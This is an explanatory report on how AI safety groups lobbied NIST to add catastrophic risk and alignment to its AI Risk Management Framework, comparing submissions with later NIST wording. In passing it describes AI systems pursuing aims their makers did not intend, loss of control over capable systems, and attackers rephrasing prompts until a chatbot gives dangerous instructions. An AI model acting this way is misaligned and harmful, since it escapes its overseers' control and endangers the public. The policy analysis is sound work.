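# Submissions by AI safety organizations asking government risk frameworks to cover extreme risks

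## Government consultations on AI risk and the groups that answer them

Government bodies often invite comments before they issue rules or guidance on artificial intelligence, and anyone may respond, including companies, trade associations, universities and private citizens. Since 2021, university centers and nonprofits that work on AI safety have used these consultations to ask that official frameworks cover catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the loss of control over a powerful system, as well as everyday harms like biased hiring software. Many of their submissions went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which wrote the US government's main guidance on AI risk.

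### NIST and its voluntary framework

NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, works on measurement and technical standards. It does not regulate AI companies and cannot fine them. In a law dated January 1, 2021, Congress gave NIST's director two years to develop "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" in collaboration with other agencies and private organizations, and required periodic updates (U.S. Code, *Standards for artificial intelligence*, 2021). Congress wanted common definitions for the properties that make an AI system trustworthy, and listed safety, security, privacy, fairness, explainability and several others. Congress did not list catastrophe, but nothing in the law prevents NIST from treating catastrophe under safety.

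NIST wrote in the Federal Register (2021), the US government's daily gazette, that a risk framework was needed because people disagreed about what trustworthy AI means and who is responsible for it at each stage of a system's life. It proposed a catalog of outcomes and approaches from which organizations could choose, and ruled out uniform requirements.

NIST published version 1.0 of the resulting AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. Organizations may follow all, some or none of it, and NIST does not audit their use of it. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) does not prescribe a risk tolerance, which is how much risk an organization is ready to bear to reach its aims. Where no law or industry norm sets a limit, the organization sets its own.

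Voluntary frameworks can gain legal force when laws refer to them. According to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations*, state legislatures increasingly point AI developers toward voluntary frameworks such as NIST's. In May 2026, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives that would require federal agencies to use NIST's AI RMF. A sentence that NIST adds to an optional document may therefore become binding a few years later, which is probably a large part of why safety groups comment on these documents.

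In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "superintelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). NIST's newest documents use the new wording. Its topic page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*, but the AI RMF has kept its name.

### The four functions of the AI RMF

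The practical part of the framework is its Core, which NIST divided into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each function has categories and subcategories, which are short statements of outcomes an organization should reach. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) has the full list.

Govern covers policies, training and responsibility. The hospital names an executive who answers for the software and writes down who may switch it off.

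In the Map function, an organization identifies the system's purpose, its users and the people it could harm. The hospital records that the vendor trained the software on adults and that staff on a busy night shift may still use it on children. NIST intends this work to inform a first decision on whether to go ahead with the system.

Under Measure, the hospital tests the software by running it on last year's cases and counting the heart attacks it ranked as minor. One subcategory calls for showing that the remaining risk stays within the organization's tolerance and that the system can fail safely.

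Under Manage, the organization acts on the results. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), an early sketch of the framework, lists five options: avoiding, mitigating, sharing, transferring or accepting a risk. The hospital might keep the software for adults, with a nurse checking each ranking, and drop it for children.

NIST publishes companion documents, called profiles, that each apply the AI RMF to one technology or setting. It released one for generative AI in July 2024.

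### From request for information to final text

NIST took 18 months to develop the first version of the AI RMF and lists the steps in its *AI RMF Development* (2021). It began with a request for information (RFI) on July 29, 2021. Agencies usually issue an RFI before they have a draft, so commenters can still influence what the document will cover. NIST asked, among other things, what makes AI risk hard to manage, which features of trustworthy AI it had overlooked, and which existing standards it should consider. It also accepted ideas on any other relevant topic and promised to publish relevant comments received by the deadline.

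The concept paper followed on December 13, 2021. In its eight pages, NIST set out the scope, a definition of risk and the proposed functions, and asked reviewers six questions, the last of which was what, if anything, was missing. NIST released a full first draft in time for a workshop in March 2022 and took written feedback on it until April 29. It released a second draft in August and held another workshop on it in October. By then most of the structure was in place, so it was late to propose a new chapter.

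NIST released the final text on January 26, 2023, and announced that it had received about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts from more than 240 organizations. A handful of these organizations were safety groups.

NIST has since begun revising version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, according to the framework's web page. It also consults on narrower documents, and in November 2026 it opened *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment. "Uplift" in this field usually means the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

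### The organizations that comment

The first filing from UC Berkeley (2021) has six signatories, five of them from two research centers. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), which houses an AI Security Initiative, studies how digital security problems will develop. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, founded by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, does technical research on AI systems that remain beneficial to people as they become more capable.

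The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and nuclear weapons. It published the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017 and an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at the University of Oxford and is now an independent nonprofit. Its researchers study how governments and companies should handle advanced AI.

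The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge researches threats that could end or cripple civilization, including engineered pandemics and AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, studies similar threats. Seth Baum founded it with Anthony Barrett, the first signatory of the Berkeley filing, so the commenters are less varied than they appear.

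The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is in Berkeley but is not part of the university there. It spent two decades working on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy. In 2023 it organized a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies signed it.

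The Center for AI Policy started in Washington in 2023 to lobby Congress for binding safety rules on the most powerful models.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security works on epidemics and biological weapons. It began working on AI out of concern that a model could help someone make a pathogen.

### What they ask for

Three requests recur in the submissions. One is a named category for catastrophic risk, so that a company working through the framework has to address the subject under its own heading. The groups do not all define the term the same way. The Berkeley submission cited Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who define a catastrophe as an event of global scale with, for example, millions of deaths or trillions of dollars in losses. It also cited the judge Richard Posner, who included low probability in his definition. Under Posner's wording, an AI disaster that experts came to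 think likely would no longer count as a catastrophe, which would be odd in a risk framework.

Some groups also ask for red lines, which are risks, capabilities or uses that the framework declares unacceptable, so that work must stop or never start. The Berkeley group made a mild version of this request, asking NIST to encourage organizations to consider entirely avoiding systems that pose unacceptable risks to rights, values or safety. This leaves each organization to decide what is unacceptable. In a strict version, the government draws the line itself, for example at any model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon. NIST is poorly placed to do that because it has no enforcement power and Congress told it to keep the framework voluntary.

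The remaining request is for a frontier tier, a separate set of expectations for the most capable general models. A model usually qualifies based on the computing power used to train it or its results on tests of dangerous capabilities. NIST's concept paper also contains "Implementation Tiers", but these concern whether an organization has enough staff, tools and procedures to manage its risks, regardless of how powerful its models are. An early version of the frontier tier appears in Berkeley's 2021 filing, which proposed that NIST treat a system's generality (the breadth of tasks to which people can adapt it) as a characteristic that affects trustworthiness, but set no threshold.

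### One organization, one intended use

The AI RMF defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be, which does not exclude catastrophes. For example, a one in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills ten million people amounts to 100 expected deaths a year, which ought to put it near the top of most companies' lists of risks. But such risks can still be missed, depending on who does the calculation and what figures they have.

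A company that assesses risk for its own purposes counts mainly its own losses, which cannot exceed what it owns. If an accident ruins both the company and a city, most of the damage falls outside the company's accounts. A level of risk that makes sense for the company can therefore be far too high for everyone else. Small risks also add up across companies. If 100 developers each accept an independent 0.1 percent chance of disaster per year, the chance of at least one disaster in a given year is about 9.5 percent, a figure that appears in no single developer's risk file.

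The focus on intended use causes a separate problem. Under Map, an organization documents the system's purpose, users and setting, then estimates the likelihood of each impact from sources such as expected use, past uses in similar contexts and public incident reports. This works well enough for the hospital's software. But a general model that writes code and answers chemistry questions has no single purpose to document, and there are no incident reports for a catastrophe that has never happened. The Berkeley group made the first of these points in 2021, arguing that intended uses were a necessary place to start but that NIST should also give guidance that works when nobody knows how people will use or misuse a system. They added that failures in general models could affect several high-stakes sectors at once.

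NIST had already written in the 2021 notice that the framework should consider secondary uses and misuses, and the finished Map function includes anticipating risks beyond intended use. There is also a decent case for letting users of the framework set their own risk tolerance, because the same document has to serve a bank, a hospital and a maker of farm machinery. NIST described acceptable risk as "highly contextual" and warned that trying to eliminate risk altogether can waste scarce resources. That case holds for the hospital but is much weaker for the maker of a general-purpose model, because the people who would bear the worst outcomes have no say in how much risk the maker tolerates.

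### Judging influence by comparing texts

The usual way to tell whether a submission changed anything is to compare the draft, the submission and the later official text. A request counts as adopted, partly adopted or declined depending on how much of its wording or substance appears in the later text.

NIST's wording sometimes closely matches a submission's. In September 2021 researchers at Berkeley recommended that a diverse, multidisciplinary team "representing multiple departments of the organization" identify risks, together with a diverse set of outside stakeholders. Three months later, a note on the Map function in NIST's concept paper used the same six words between the same two ideas, but added "ideally" before the part about outsiders. Berkeley very likely supplied the 2021 sentence, unless both parties copied a third text. Version 1.0, published in 2023, doesn't mention departments.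 Its Core calls for "diverse and multidisciplinary perspectives, potentially including the views of AI actors outside the organization", a general idea that could have come from anyone.

In most cases, credit is harder to assign because several commenters often want the same thing. Berkeley and two other researchers who answered the same RFI, Englander and Wang (2021), all urged NIST to keep in close touch with AI safety researchers. Berkeley also wanted templates for reporting AI incidents, while Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, used its response to promote the AI Incident Database, which it supports. If NIST later writes about incident reporting, it will be hard to tell whose comments influenced it. The safety groups' submissions are also not independent of one another. While NIST's first draft was open for comment, Barrett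 posted on an online forum inviting anyone in AI safety or governance who was preparing comments to discuss them.

An agency may also have planned a passage before anyone asked for it, as with misuse in the 2021 notice. Some influence happens in discussions that leave no text to compare. NIST held three workshops while it wrote the AI RMF, and says it also held many small group meetings.

Published reasons would settle many of these doubts, but NIST gave very few. It made the comments public, but its development page mentions only one summary of them, a brief one covering responses to the 2021 RFI. The page lists no summaries for the concept paper or either draft, and no replies to individual commenters. In FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft*, a spokesperson outlines what was new in the second draft without giving reasons for the changes,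 which included clearer outcomes in the Core, a section on the framework's audience and an explanation of how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software.

US agencies that issue binding regulations generally have to answer significant comments, and a court can strike down a rule if they do not. Agencies have no such duty when they issue voluntary guidance. NIST sometimes explains its response to comments a little more than it did for the AI RMF. When it revised a draft cybersecurity profile for semiconductor manufacturers in December 2026, NIST (2026) announced three significant changes "to address community feedback", including making clearer that the profile is voluntary. NIST did not attribute any of the changes to a particular commenter in the announcement.

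## The 2021 request for information and NIST's concept paper

NIST gave the public three weeks to answer its July 2021 request and then extended the deadline to September 15. None of the twelve topics in the request mentioned catastrophe, but NIST wrote in the Federal Register that it wanted to manage risks to "individuals, organizations, and society". The safety groups based much of their case on the word "society".

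They also objected to two lines in NIST's list of eight attributes for the framework. In one, NIST promised to help people manage AI risks "for their intended use cases or scenarios". In the other, it expected that some aspects of trustworthiness would not be "sufficiently developed" for the first version.

### Berkeley and "societal-scale" risk

The Berkeley group asked NIST to define societal-scale issues broadly enough to cover threats to democracy and security, threats to human rights and wellbeing, and global catastrophes. Disinformation that sways an election would fall under democracy and security, and the energy use of ever larger language models under wellbeing. Catastrophes would include accidents, misuse and unintended effects that harm large numbers of people, in the near or the long term. As a near-term example, the group cited nuclear strategists' argument that developments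 in AI could make nuclear forces less stable and so raise the chance of war. For the longer term, they worried that systems would become harder to control as they became more capable. They wanted version 1.0 to cover all these issues because risk decisions that organizations make now could affect the long-term risks.

Berkeley's list put catastrophe next to disinformation, so NIST could accept it without singling out catastrophic risk. This was useful given Englander and Wang's complaint, in their own answer, that decision makers often dismiss catastrophic AI risk as "science fiction" without looking at the arguments. But a company could deal with polarization, consider societal risk covered, and never think about a disaster.

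The Berkeley group pointed out that NIST had contradicted itself, since one paragraph of the notice covered secondary uses and misuses while the attribute quoted above covered only intended uses. They suggested borrowing the "misuse case" from cybersecurity, a short description of how an attacker or a careless authorized user could cause harm with a system. For example, a company that builds a chemistry tutor for homework might describe a user who tries to learn how to make a nerve agent by asking many innocent-looking questions. The company would then write down how much help the tutor would give and what would stop it. The group acknowledged that nobody had yet written detailed guidance of this kind for AI, and that NIST might need to do more research first.

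They cited OpenAI as a precedent for their request about avoiding systems with unacceptable risks, since it already reviewed applications built on its platform and refused some categories of use. They acknowledged that a voluntary framework is poorly suited to protecting people outside the company, because it can at most remind the company that a disaster would damage its reputation. They therefore suggested that NIST coordinate the framework with stronger instruments, such as certification before deployment in high-risk settings.

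### A formula from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

Baum, who filed for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, also asked for explicit treatment of catastrophic risk and offered NIST a way to do it. Engineers and public health officials often define the risk of an event as

Risk = Probability × Consequence

where the probability covers a set period, such as a year. Baum's addition was that the consequence should include harm to society as well as harm to the organization.

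That addition greatly changes the answer. For example, a developer worth $2 billion might have a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an accident that costs the public $500 billion (invented figures). If the developer counts only its own losses, it can lose at most $2 billion, so its expected loss is $200,000 a year, perhaps one engineer's salary. If it counts society's losses, the expected loss is $50 million a year, which would justify a large safety team.

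The formula helps people consider catastrophes, but it is a poor guide to how worried they should be, because the probability is hard to estimate. If the true chance is 1 in a million, the $50 million becomes $500,000, and no company has data that could distinguish the two cases for an accident that has never happened. Baum wrote that many AI developers are poorly equipped to estimate the odds of novel or rare events. He thought they might be better at judging specific factors that raise or lower the risk, but conceded that experts might disagree about how much each factor matters, and suggested that NIST do research to fill the gap. James Howard, who contributed to the filing from Englander and Wang, called quantifying risk the greatest challenge of all and described catch-all methods as "hit or miss at best".

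Baum also recommended that organizations repeat their risk analyses at least once a year, arguing that a one-time analysis would miss risks from future systems. Englander went further than any other commenter in discussing the causes of AI risk. He named technology races between companies or nations as perhaps the greatest factor, because competitors have a reason to cut corners on safety. He also raised the possibility of treaties, which are well outside NIST's remit.

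### FLI's two lenses

The Future of Life Institute's *Response to the request for Information* contains ten comments. The first argued that long-term, improbable, systemic and severe effects are among the hardest AI risks to evaluate, and asked NIST to look at them through the "lenses" of aggregate risk and alignment.

The aggregate lens concerns effects that look small in any one place and become serious because so many people use the same system. FLI's main example was a recommendation algorithm on social media that sometimes steers people toward radicalizing content. Most users come away unaffected, but FLI supposed that 0.1 percent do not. On a platform with 100 million users, that is

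0.001 × 100,000,000 = 100,000 people

or roughly the population of a small city. Ordinary testing could easily miss this. A trial with 1,000 users would contain one affected person on average, and about 37 percent of such trials would contain none (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about 0.37). Even when the one person turned up, the company would struggle to say whether the algorithm was to blame. So FLI wanted NIST to develop indicators and standards that let organizations measure the combined effect of their products after release.

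FLI's other example was a self-driving car that fails in conditions its makers could not easily foresee in training. Each car rarely encounters those conditions, but a large enough fleet will encounter them regularly.

FLI introduced the lens as covering "low probability, high consequence effects", but in both examples the harm is improbable only for the individual and close to certain across the whole population. An AI-assisted pandemic is different because it may never happen at all. A company would also need different methods to deal with it, since monitoring after release catches the 100,000 radicalized people, but a pandemic has to be prevented beforehand.

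The alignment lens concerns whether a system pursues what people intended. FLI worried mostly about increasingly general systems. It said these can become extremely unsafe or unpredictable if their makers deploy powerful versions that do not share the intended objectives. It quoted the White House budget office, which had warned federal agencies that an AI system's pursuit of its goals might diverge from human intent. FLI went further and wrote that some plausible forms of misalignment could endanger human life as a whole, citing Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* among other works.

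FLI asked for training on the known pitfalls of powerful systems, monitoring for early signs of safety problems, standards for how developers design a system's incentives, and safety requirements for anyone applying for government AI research money. It also asked NIST to plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, a principle from its own Asilomar list. An existential risk is usually one that threatens humanity's survival or permanently ruins its future. Baum's formula also calculates expected impact, so the same doubt about probabilities applies here.

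### Generality and loyalty as marks of trustworthiness

NIST had asked whether its list of trustworthiness characteristics, which included accuracy, privacy and safety, was missing anything. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Berkeley group both answered "generality". FLI described a scale from narrow systems to general ones, and listed abilities that might place a system higher on it, such as transferring skills between tasks, planning, and improving itself. It argued that general systems need more testing because they will make different kinds of unexpected decisions than narrow systems do. It also cited research on how to quantify generality.

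Generality fits oddly on that list because a more general system deserves more scrutiny, while a more accurate, private or safe one deserves more trust. The Berkeley group seems to have noticed this, since they offered NIST the alternative of treating generality as a factor that affects the other characteristics. They also suggested that an AI system should count as less trustworthy if nobody has assessed its generality, which makes more sense to me because it bases trust on the assessment. They hoped for a test that would be quick and cheap for the many narrow systems and would pick out the few general ones for longer and deeper review.

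FLI also argued that calculating a system's risk should not require certainty about how it will be used, because the public will find uses for a general system that its makers never imagined. It contrasted this approach with the European Commission's proposed AI Act, which at that time relied heavily on use to decide whether a system was high-risk. As a partial remedy, FLI proposed red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, and better guidance on how a system can recognize requests it was not designed to handle.

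"Loyalty" was FLI's own idea. An AI system is loyal to someone to the extent that it successfully serves that person's goals and interests. Because a system has no interests of its own, its developers decide whose interests it will serve. For example, a financial adviser program might appear to work for the customer but favor funds on which its maker earns a commission. Even if its forecasts were accurate and its data secure, the customer would be wrong to rely on it. FLI wanted such conflicts of interest disclosed, especially where AI stands in for doctors, lawyers, therapists and financial advisers, whose professions already have a duty to the client.

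Loyalty has little to do with catastrophe directly, and complete loyalty could make misuse worse, because the system would help its user build a weapon. FLI briefly addressed this by allowing degrees of loyalty and social limits on it, such as a rule against breaking international human rights law, but did not explain who would set the limits.

Two further proposals concerned what NIST should do when little is known. FLI wanted a database to which companies could report AI failures and near misses. Partnership on AI had recommended its AI Incident Database to NIST, but that database relies on public sources, and FLI thought companies would disclose more if NIST kept their reports confidential and anonymous. That is probably right, but journalists, customers and outside researchers could not check the reports. Berkeley's proposal for voluntary standard templates would have avoided this trade-off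 because it did not specify where reports would go.

FLI also said it was "alarmed" by NIST's line about aspects of trustworthiness that were not sufficiently developed. It called ignoring an uncertain risk especially negligent when the harm could be irreversible and catastrophic, and proposed a ninth attribute, on communicating new research and managing uncertainty. At a minimum, it wanted NIST to tell people that a possible risk exists and needs more study, as the Food and Drug Administration does with safety alerts for medicines. The Berkeley group was less concerned about this, and expected that good guidance on some technical aspects of safety would take longer than the first version allowed.

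### FLI's words in the concept paper

NIST published its concept paper three months after the deadline. The overview, on page 2, includes two sentences on catastrophic risk that follow the opening of FLI's filing almost word for word. The table shows the two passages side by side, in order.

| Future of Life Institute, 2021 | NIST, December 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "One of the greatest challenges in managing AI risks" | "managing AI risks presents unique challenges. An example" | From one of the greatest challenges to an example |
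| "the evaluation of effects from AI systems" | The same | None |
| "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" | The same | None |
| "Proactively tackling scenarios" | "Tackling scenarios" | "Proactively" removed |
| "catastrophic or even existential risks to society" | "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks to society" | "Existential" removed, "costly outcomes" added |
| "should incorporate two lenses" | "should consider" | Weaker verb, no lenses |
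| "managing the aggregate risks from low probability, high consequence effects" | The same | None |
| "the need to proactively ensure the alignment" | "the need to ensure the alignment" | "Proactively" removed again |
| "evermore powerful advanced or general AI systems" | "ever more powerful advanced AI systems" | "Or general" removed |

The two texts share two unbroken runs of twenty words each, which is too much for coincidence. A common source is also unlikely, because FLI wrote its sentence to answer the first topic in NIST's request, on the greatest challenges in managing AI risk. The overlap is therefore strong evidence that FLI's submission shaped the concept paper. NIST wrote that the paper incorporated input from the request and from an October workshop, but did not credit FLI for the passage.

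The edits all make the passage less specific. Without "existential," it still logically covers the end of humanity, which would be a catastrophe, but a reader can take "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks" to mean a large fine or a failed product. Dropping "or general" matters somewhat less, because the most powerful advanced systems were likely to be general anyway. But FLI and Berkeley had wanted general systems treated separately, and the passage no longer referred to generality.

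I think the change from "incorporate" to "consider" weakened FLI's proposal more than either of these did. FLI had told NIST what to put in the framework, but NIST turned this into advice for whoever addresses such scenarios and took on no duty itself. It also left out both of FLI's examples. Without the recommendation algorithm example, most readers would take "aggregate risks" to mean rare disasters and miss the harm to 0.1 percent of users.

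NIST also did not carry the passage over into the paper's twelve sample categories for the four functions. One category covered assessing the likelihood and consequences of events, but none mentioned catastrophe or alignment, so a company could have followed all twelve without considering either.

### What else NIST took up and left out

| Request | Who made it | Concept paper |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk in scope | Berkeley, Baum, Future of Life Institute | Adopted, in the page 2 passage only |
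| Alignment of advanced systems | Future of Life Institute | Adopted, in the same passage |
| Existential risk by name | Future of Life Institute | Declined |
| Harm to society as part of the consequence | Baum | Partly adopted: NIST defined risk by probability and consequence, and separately listed society among those at risk |
| Assessment beyond intended uses | Berkeley, Future of Life Institute | Partly adopted: NIST cut the line Berkeley had criticized, but still defined a system's context by its "intended use" |
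| Avoiding systems with unacceptable risks | Berkeley | Partly adopted: the Map function informs decisions to stop development or not to deploy |
| Ease of use as an attribute | Berkeley | Adopted |
| Generality | Berkeley, Future of Life Institute | Declined |
| Loyalty | Future of Life Institute | Declined |
| Incident templates or database | Berkeley, Future of Life Institute | Declined |
| A ninth attribute on uncertain science | Future of Life Institute | Declined, though NIST cut the sentence that had alarmed FLI |

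NIST did not necessarily reject all of these suggestions. The concept paper has no list of trustworthiness characteristics, so there was no obvious place for generality or loyalty, and NIST left the column for subcategories blank. An incident database might have been too much detail for eight pages. The missing word "existential" is better evidence of a decision, because someone at NIST had FLI's sentence and rewrote that part of it.

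It is also doubtful that the submissions from Baum and Berkeley led to the partial adoptions. NIST had already mentioned society in its July notice and listed avoiding a risk as one possible response, and its definition of risk is a standard one, so it may not have needed their prompting.

### Replies in early 2022

NIST invited feedback on the concept paper until January 25, 2022. The Future of Life Institute (2022) replied that day that it strongly supported NIST's "sensible inclusion" of aggregate risks and alignment, and thanked NIST for emphasizing them. FLI did not mention in the letter that it had supplied the wording.

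FLI accepted that most people would use the framework for narrow AI, but urged NIST to cover general-purpose systems and "foundation models" (large models that developers adapt for many different products) throughout. It asked NIST to write "domains" and "uses" in the plural, so that nobody would assume a system has a single purpose. It also raised loyalty again, this time as an intermediate step toward alignment for narrow systems. This argument is better than the one it made in 2021, because a program that secretly serves its maker and one that pursues the wrong goal both do something other than what they appear to do.

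FLI also asked NIST to recognize a class of applications and development practices that are unacceptable however much a company does to reduce their risk, and perhaps to publish a list of them. Its candidates were physical and cyber weaponry, AI-powered viruses and hacking tools, and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system is used to improve itself. It cited a German government commission that had advised considering a full or partial ban on the riskiest systems. FLI acknowledged that NIST is not a regulator, so such a list would not have been binding, but other governments and courts could have referred to it.

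FLI had a smaller objection to NIST's definition of risk, which included good outcomes as well as bad ones. It feared that companies under commercial pressure would fill their "risk" files with benefits. It suggested that NIST stress the importance of finding negative outcomes and ask organizations to document how they had weighed positive and negative outcomes.

In the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, researchers at the University of Cambridge quoted the catastrophic-risk passage in full and strongly agreed with it. To show that others shared the concern, they cited a 2015 open letter with 8,000 signatories, the companies OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the British government, which had written in its 2021 AI strategy that it took the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence seriously. FLI had organized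 the open letter, so the letter's support was less independent of the passage's origin than it looked.

The Cambridge group, who were existential-risk researchers, wanted NIST to write a profile for foundation models, partly because one flaw in such a model can cause failures in many products at once. They also warned against letting risks that nobody can yet measure "fall through the cracks", and quoted the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in support. The Chamber had asked NIST to address these risks too, but with reasonable steps that would not limit innovation and investment. The two groups probably disagreed about how much companies should have to do.

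They mainly advised NIST to keep the framework as proposed and "not water it down", and specifically to retain the catastrophic-risk language in the first draft. NIST removed it, as Schuett and Anderljung pointed out that April in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2022).

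## The 2022 drafts and the final AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published the first full draft of the AI RMF on March 17, 2022. Without explanation, NIST had removed the concept paper's passage on catastrophic risk, most of which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had written. The safety groups spent the rest of the year trying to get the subject back in. In August, NIST restored part of it in a sentence about when to stop work on a dangerous system.

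### The March draft

NIST's draft contained two faint traces of the old passage. A figure of possible harms included large-scale damage to the financial system or the global supply chain. In a paragraph on measurement, NIST wrote that some AI risks have a low probability in the short term but "a high likelihood for adverse impacts". This is close to a contradiction, but NIST presumably meant that an event can be unlikely and still do great damage.

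NIST did keep the idea that some systems should not be developed or deployed. Its concept paper had listed stopping development and refraining from deployment among the decisions the Map function should inform. In March it added that unacceptable risks raise the question of whether anyone should design, develop or deploy a system "at all". Under the Manage function, an organization could decommission a system entirely if its risks were too significant and the organization could not sufficiently address them.

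NIST also changed its definition of risk twice. FLI had complained in January that the concept paper's definition counted good outcomes as well as bad ones. The March draft defined risk as the extent to which an event negatively influences a person, group, organization or system. In August, NIST went back to a measure of probability and consequences, which may be "positive, negative, or both".

NIST also dropped the concept paper's Implementation Tiers, which concerned an organization's own staff, tools and procedures, but said it might add them later if people found them helpful. The Berkeley group replied that the tiers would not have great value for many users, and that omitting them might help avoid confusion with the risk tiers in the EU's AI Act. NIST never restored the tiers. The Berkeley group may have given up something useful, because the tiers were the only part of the concept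 paper that could have distinguished a thorough user of the framework from a superficial one.

### Three requests to restore the passage

NIST accepted comments until April 29. GovAI, Berkeley and FLI all asked it to restore the removed passage or its substance. GovAI and Berkeley quoted the passage in full, and Berkeley suggested that NIST either adapt it or reinsert it.

Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) wrote *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* for the Berkeley group. Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student, later became known as the head of the Center for AI Safety. They repeated their 2021 warning that failures in one general model could spread across high-stakes sectors, this time naming GPT-3 and PaLM as examples of such models. These models also have emergent properties, meaning unplanned abilities or faults that appear as a model grows. They added that it costs less to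 deal with a risk early than late, and credited the point to two speakers at NIST's March workshop, one of them from FLI.

The Berkeley group also objected to NIST's statement that the framework would respond to new risks as they emerge "rather than enumerating all known risks in advance". Responding to risks as they emerge works when the first accident is small enough to learn from, but the group pointed out that it is inadequate for an event already identified as potentially catastrophic and irreversible. NIST removed the quoted phrase from its next draft.

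Both Berkeley and GovAI cited as a precedent SP 800-30, NIST's 2012 guide to assessing risks to information systems, whose scale for rating the impact of an event includes a "severe or catastrophic adverse effect". As Schuett and Anderljung quoted it, an event might get this rating if it left an organization unable to perform a primary function, caused major damage to its assets or a major financial loss, or killed people or inflicted life-threatening injuries. The Berkeley group traced a path to the scale from NIST's well-known Cybersecurity Framework, which refers to one NIST publication that in turn refers to another.

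The precedent is a good answer to anyone who thinks the word "catastrophic" doesn't belong in NIST guidance, but it gives little support to the larger claim. An event needs to meet only one of the conditions, so a ransomware attack that left a hospital unable to treat patients for a week would qualify, and so would a company's major financial loss. A pandemic that killed ten million people would get much the same rating as the ransomware attack. The scale also mentions harm to "the Nation" but not to the world. The Berkeley group described it as covering effects on "a society", and in its own guidance changed the wording to add society as a whole.

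NIST did not restore the passage, but a remnant of it appears in the August draft. The concept paper had described effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact". The August draft kept these four properties in the same order but paired each with its opposite, so that an effect could be long-term or short-term, for example. The description therefore fits every possible effect of an AI system, which none of the three groups could have wanted. NIST kept this wording in the executive summary of version 1.0.

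### FLI's six kinds of aggregate risk

The Future of Life Institute had tied catastrophe to aggregate risk since 2021. In its April letter, it divided aggregate risk into six kinds and briefly defined each.

| Kind | What FLI meant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated | Small harms add up over time to a major one | A program that summarizes medical records makes tiny errors, and after ten years doctors can no longer rely on the files |
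| Accrued | An event that is unlikely in any short period becomes fairly likely over a longer one | A 1 percent yearly chance of a disastrous failure |
| Correlation | Many users or copies make the same decision at once | Two hundred funds use one trading model, and all of them sell in the same minute |
| Latent | Harm is absent at release and appears with new uses, new conditions or a larger model | A scan reader works well until the hospital buys a different scanner |
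| Compounding | Harm occurs only if something else also goes wrong | A plant's control software is safe unless the network fails during a heat wave |
| Adversarial | Someone searches for inputs that make the system cause harm | An attacker tries thousands of phrasings until a chatbot gives dangerous instructions |

Accrued risk is the easiest to work out. If a system has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance that it gets through 30 years without one is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 0.74. So

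1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

and the chance of at least one disaster is about 26 percent. It passes one half in the 69th year. A manager who looks only at next year's figure, as an annual budget encourages, would see 1 percent every time.

The calculation depends on where the 1 percent comes from. Suppose engineers think there is a 10 percent chance that the system has a hidden flaw, and that a flawed system would have a 10 percent chance of failing disastrously each year. The chance for the first year is again 1 percent. But over 30 years it is only about 9.6 percent, because a system without the flaw never fails, and each year without a disaster makes the flaw less likely. Much of the uncertainty about new AI systems is of this sort, so 26 percent may be too high even when 1 percent is right for the first year.

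Correlated failures are harder to catch because testing one copy of the trading model would show nothing wrong. Selling when prices fall may be sensible for one fund, but the crash happens only when the 200 funds sell together, and no single fund has a reason to test for that.

FLI wanted red teams to look for all six kinds of risk during the Map function, "individually and in combination". Six risks have 63 possible combinations, counting each one on its own. Checking them all would be a lot of work for a small company with one product, but reasonable for the developer of a model with 100 million users. NIST did not add the typology to the framework. Both drafts and version 1.0 included a line that latent risks may grow as systems evolve, but it was in the March draft before FLI wrote. The Berkeley group repeated five of the six kinds in its next letter to NIST, omitting adversarial risk.

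### The stop-work sentence

NIST published its second draft on August 18, 2022. In the section on risk tolerance, NIST now wrote that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" in some cases where a system presents the highest risk. NIST edited this sentence before the final release. The table compares the August wording with the wording in *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening section of version 1.0.

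| August 2022 | Version 1.0, January 2023 |
|---|---|
| "In some cases where an AI system presents" | "In cases where an AI system presents" |
| "the highest risk" | "unacceptable negative risk levels" |
| "where negative impacts are imminent" | "such as where significant negative impacts are imminent" |
| "severe harms are actually occurring" | The same |
| "or catastrophic risks are present" | The same |
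| "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" | The same |
| "until risks can be sufficiently mitigated" | "until risks can be sufficiently managed" |
| Under "Risk Tolerance" | Under "Risk Prioritization" |

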